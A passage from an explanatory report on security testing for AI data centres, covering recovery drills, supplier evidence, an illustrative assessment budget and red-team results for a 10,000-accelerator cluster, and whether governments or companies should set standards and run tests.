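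In the recovery test, staff should assume that the attacker succeeded. They restore the service from a clean copy, check its firmware and weights, and measure how long this takes. They should practise with some tools unavailable, such as the usual login system, because a real attack might disable those too.

Security measures can themselves make a service less reliable. Thiergart and colleagues call for two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every link between sites. A flaw in one supplier's device then doesn't expose the data. But if each device independently fails 0.1% of the time and blocks traffic when it does, the link is down for

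1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.2%

of the time, twice as much as with one device. A second link with its own pair could make up for this. The recovery test should include the failure of one device, to check that staff don't get the link working again by removing the encryption.

### Supplier evidence, repairs and sharing

An operator can't test everything it buys, so it has to rely partly on evidence from suppliers. It should ask which firmware version an outside team reviewed, what the team could not examine, and how quickly the supplier fixed earlier flaws. The contract should also give the operator permission to test the product and publish serious findings after a reasonable delay.

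A small customer may not get these terms. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that few companies sell the key AI hardware, which leaves buyers with little leverage. Operators could jointly ask for the same evidence, just as banks can jointly test a shared supplier. Proprietary designs also make it hard for independent researchers to study how well current AI hardware is protected against side-channel attacks, according to IAPS, which thinks the protection is probably poor.

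Each finding needs an owner with the authority to fix it, a deadline and a retest with the original attack. If no fix exists, the owner should record what the operator has done to limit the harm and when it will review the finding again. Otherwise an unfixable chip flaw may disappear from the list of findings because nobody can close it.

IAPS wants companies and governments to share intelligence about near misses as well as incidents. When it published its recommendations, most AI companies had no duty to report incidents. IAPS cites OpenAI, which did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. Sharing near misses would help other operators find the same weakness before it causes an outage.

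### A worked example with 10,000 accelerators

Suppose an operator has 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 servers and rents them to five tenants, who together run 20 services. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the fully rented cluster earns about $175 million a year. The operator budgets $1 million for a year's assessment, about 0.6% of that revenue, and pays for repairs separately. All figures in this example are illustrative.

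The operator decides to prepare for attacks by criminal groups and insiders, which correspond to RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3). A $1 million assessment can't reproduce the $1 billion operation described in the SL5 draft, so passing it would show little about whether the operator could withstand an attack by the most capable states.

The dependency map shows that one management server can switch off every machine, which would stop all 20 services. Each of the two cooling loops supports ten services, and each tenant's gateway supports only that tenant's own. The operator divides the money as follows:

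| Work | Budget | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asset list and dependency map | $100,000 | It decides where the rest of the money goes |
| Gateways and tenant isolation | $150,000 | Any customer can try to attack them |
| Management network and BMCs | $200,000 | All 20 services depend on them |
| Accelerators and memory | $80,000 | Settings checks are cheap, and published attacks can be run on a sample |
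| Power and cooling bench | $120,000 | Damaged equipment could take months to replace |
| Cross-layer exercise, including staff and building | $150,000 | Separate tests may miss the route |
| Recovery drill | $100,000 | Slow recovery makes every kind of failure worse |
| Retests | $100,000 | The operator needs to know whether repairs worked |

The operator sets aside money for retesting at the start so that the first round of tests can't use it up. It spends relatively little on testing memory because a search for a new Rowhammer attack could use the whole budget and find nothing. It pays for each supplier review from the budget for the layer concerned.

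How many accelerators to test depends on how rare a weakness might be. If a fraction f of them are vulnerable, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is approximately

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of 10,000 cards are vulnerable, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one vulnerable card. If only ten are vulnerable, the sample would have to be about 2,600 for the same chance. Testing a few cards of each model and memory supplier takes less work, though an attack may still fail on a vulnerable card.

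For the cross-layer exercise, the red team starts with an ordinary tenant's account and tries to gain the ability to switch off every server. It demonstrates success on a spare rack, without interrupting any customer. Afterwards, the operator splits the management system into four parts with separate logins, adds an alarm and rehearses the restart. A different team then tries to reach the same goal.

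| Result | First test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Services the team could have stopped | 20 | 5 |
| Time until the team gained control | 22 hours | 30 hours |
| Time until defenders detected it | 31 hours | 6 hours |
| Time to restore the affected services | 16 hours | 6 hours |
| Potential downtime | 320 service-hours | 30 service-hours |

In the first test, the defenders noticed the red team nine hours after it gained control, when a real attacker could already have switched everything off. In the retest, they noticed it 24 hours before it gained control. A good response in that time might prevent any downtime, so the 30 service-hours are the downtime expected if the defenders ignored the alarm.

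Splitting the management system into four parts would alone have reduced the potential downtime to 5 × 16 = 80 service-hours, and faster recovery alone would have reduced it to 20 × 6 = 120. A patient intruder might still take over all four parts in turn, especially if the parts run the same software, so the operator should not treat them as fully independent.

The assessment has to measure recovery time in a drill with many servers. A single rack might restart in minutes, but hundreds of machines restarting together can overload the systems they depend on, as in the AWS outage of 2025. The operator could restart a quarter of the cluster during planned maintenance, then restart more of it in later drills.

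Downtime doesn't measure theft, so the operator should also record how many tenants' weights the team could have read or altered. Multiplying these results by a guessed probability of attack would not give a precise measure of risk, because two exercises can show that one attack route became harder and less damaging, but not how often anyone will try it.

The operator also has to state what it didn't test. Here that includes radio emissions, circuits hidden inside chips and the electricity grid outside the site. If a tenant later brings in a model that a foreign government might want to steal, the operator should reconsider which attackers it prepares for and its budget.

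### Who should set the rules and run the tests

IAPS wants governments to develop a standard for AI data centres in phases, beginning with current best practice. Governments could then require it when they buy services or approve exports, and companies could use it to demonstrate their security to insurers and customers. Starting early matters, according to Thiergart and colleagues, because new hardware protections take years to develop and chip designers need to know the requirements before they finalise a design.

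The argument for testing first is that a list of controls reflects the failures its writers expected. For example, the login that OpenAI's sandboxes shared was dangerous because of what it connected. An early standard could also lead companies to spend money on passing a checklist when even RAND's experts couldn't agree on what the highest security levels require.

Whether standards or testing should come first depends on the layer. Accelerator buyers need to agree on requirements now because they can't add a missing circuit after delivery. Operators can test a management network or rehearse a restart before a standard exists, and their results could improve the eventual standard.

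Proposals also differ on who should do the testing. Internal teams know the system, can test every week and can keep secrets inside the company. But they may share the designers' assumptions, and their managers may prefer a reassuring result. RAND wants external reviews starting at SL2 and an elite external team at SL3. The SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

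Outside testers are themselves a security risk because they learn how to break in. At an SL5 site, anyone without the highest internal clearance would need a constant escort in the protected areas, so a covert physical test there would be difficult. Internal teams could reasonably run the frequent tests of each layer, while outsiders run the cross-layer exercise and retest the most serious findings. The outsiders should report to the board as well as to the managers whose systems they test.

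Governments can provide three things that companies can't: secret intelligence about attackers, more thorough investigations of staff, and stronger encryption equipment. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against the most capable states, and RAND thinks reaching SL5 will probably require help from national security agencies. Companies are also likely to spend too little on preventing breaches because they bear only part of the harm to society, which IAPS gives as an economic reason for governments to step in.

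Government involvement doesn't guarantee good security. IAPS acknowledges that foreign attackers often break into even high-security government systems. RAND also warns that a company is much harder to defend if its own country's intelligence services might be the attackers. An operator can test for most outages and criminal attacks without classified help. If it invites a government team, the two should agree beforehand on who will tell the manufacturer about any flaw and by when, because an intelligence agency may want to keep the flaw secret for its own use.
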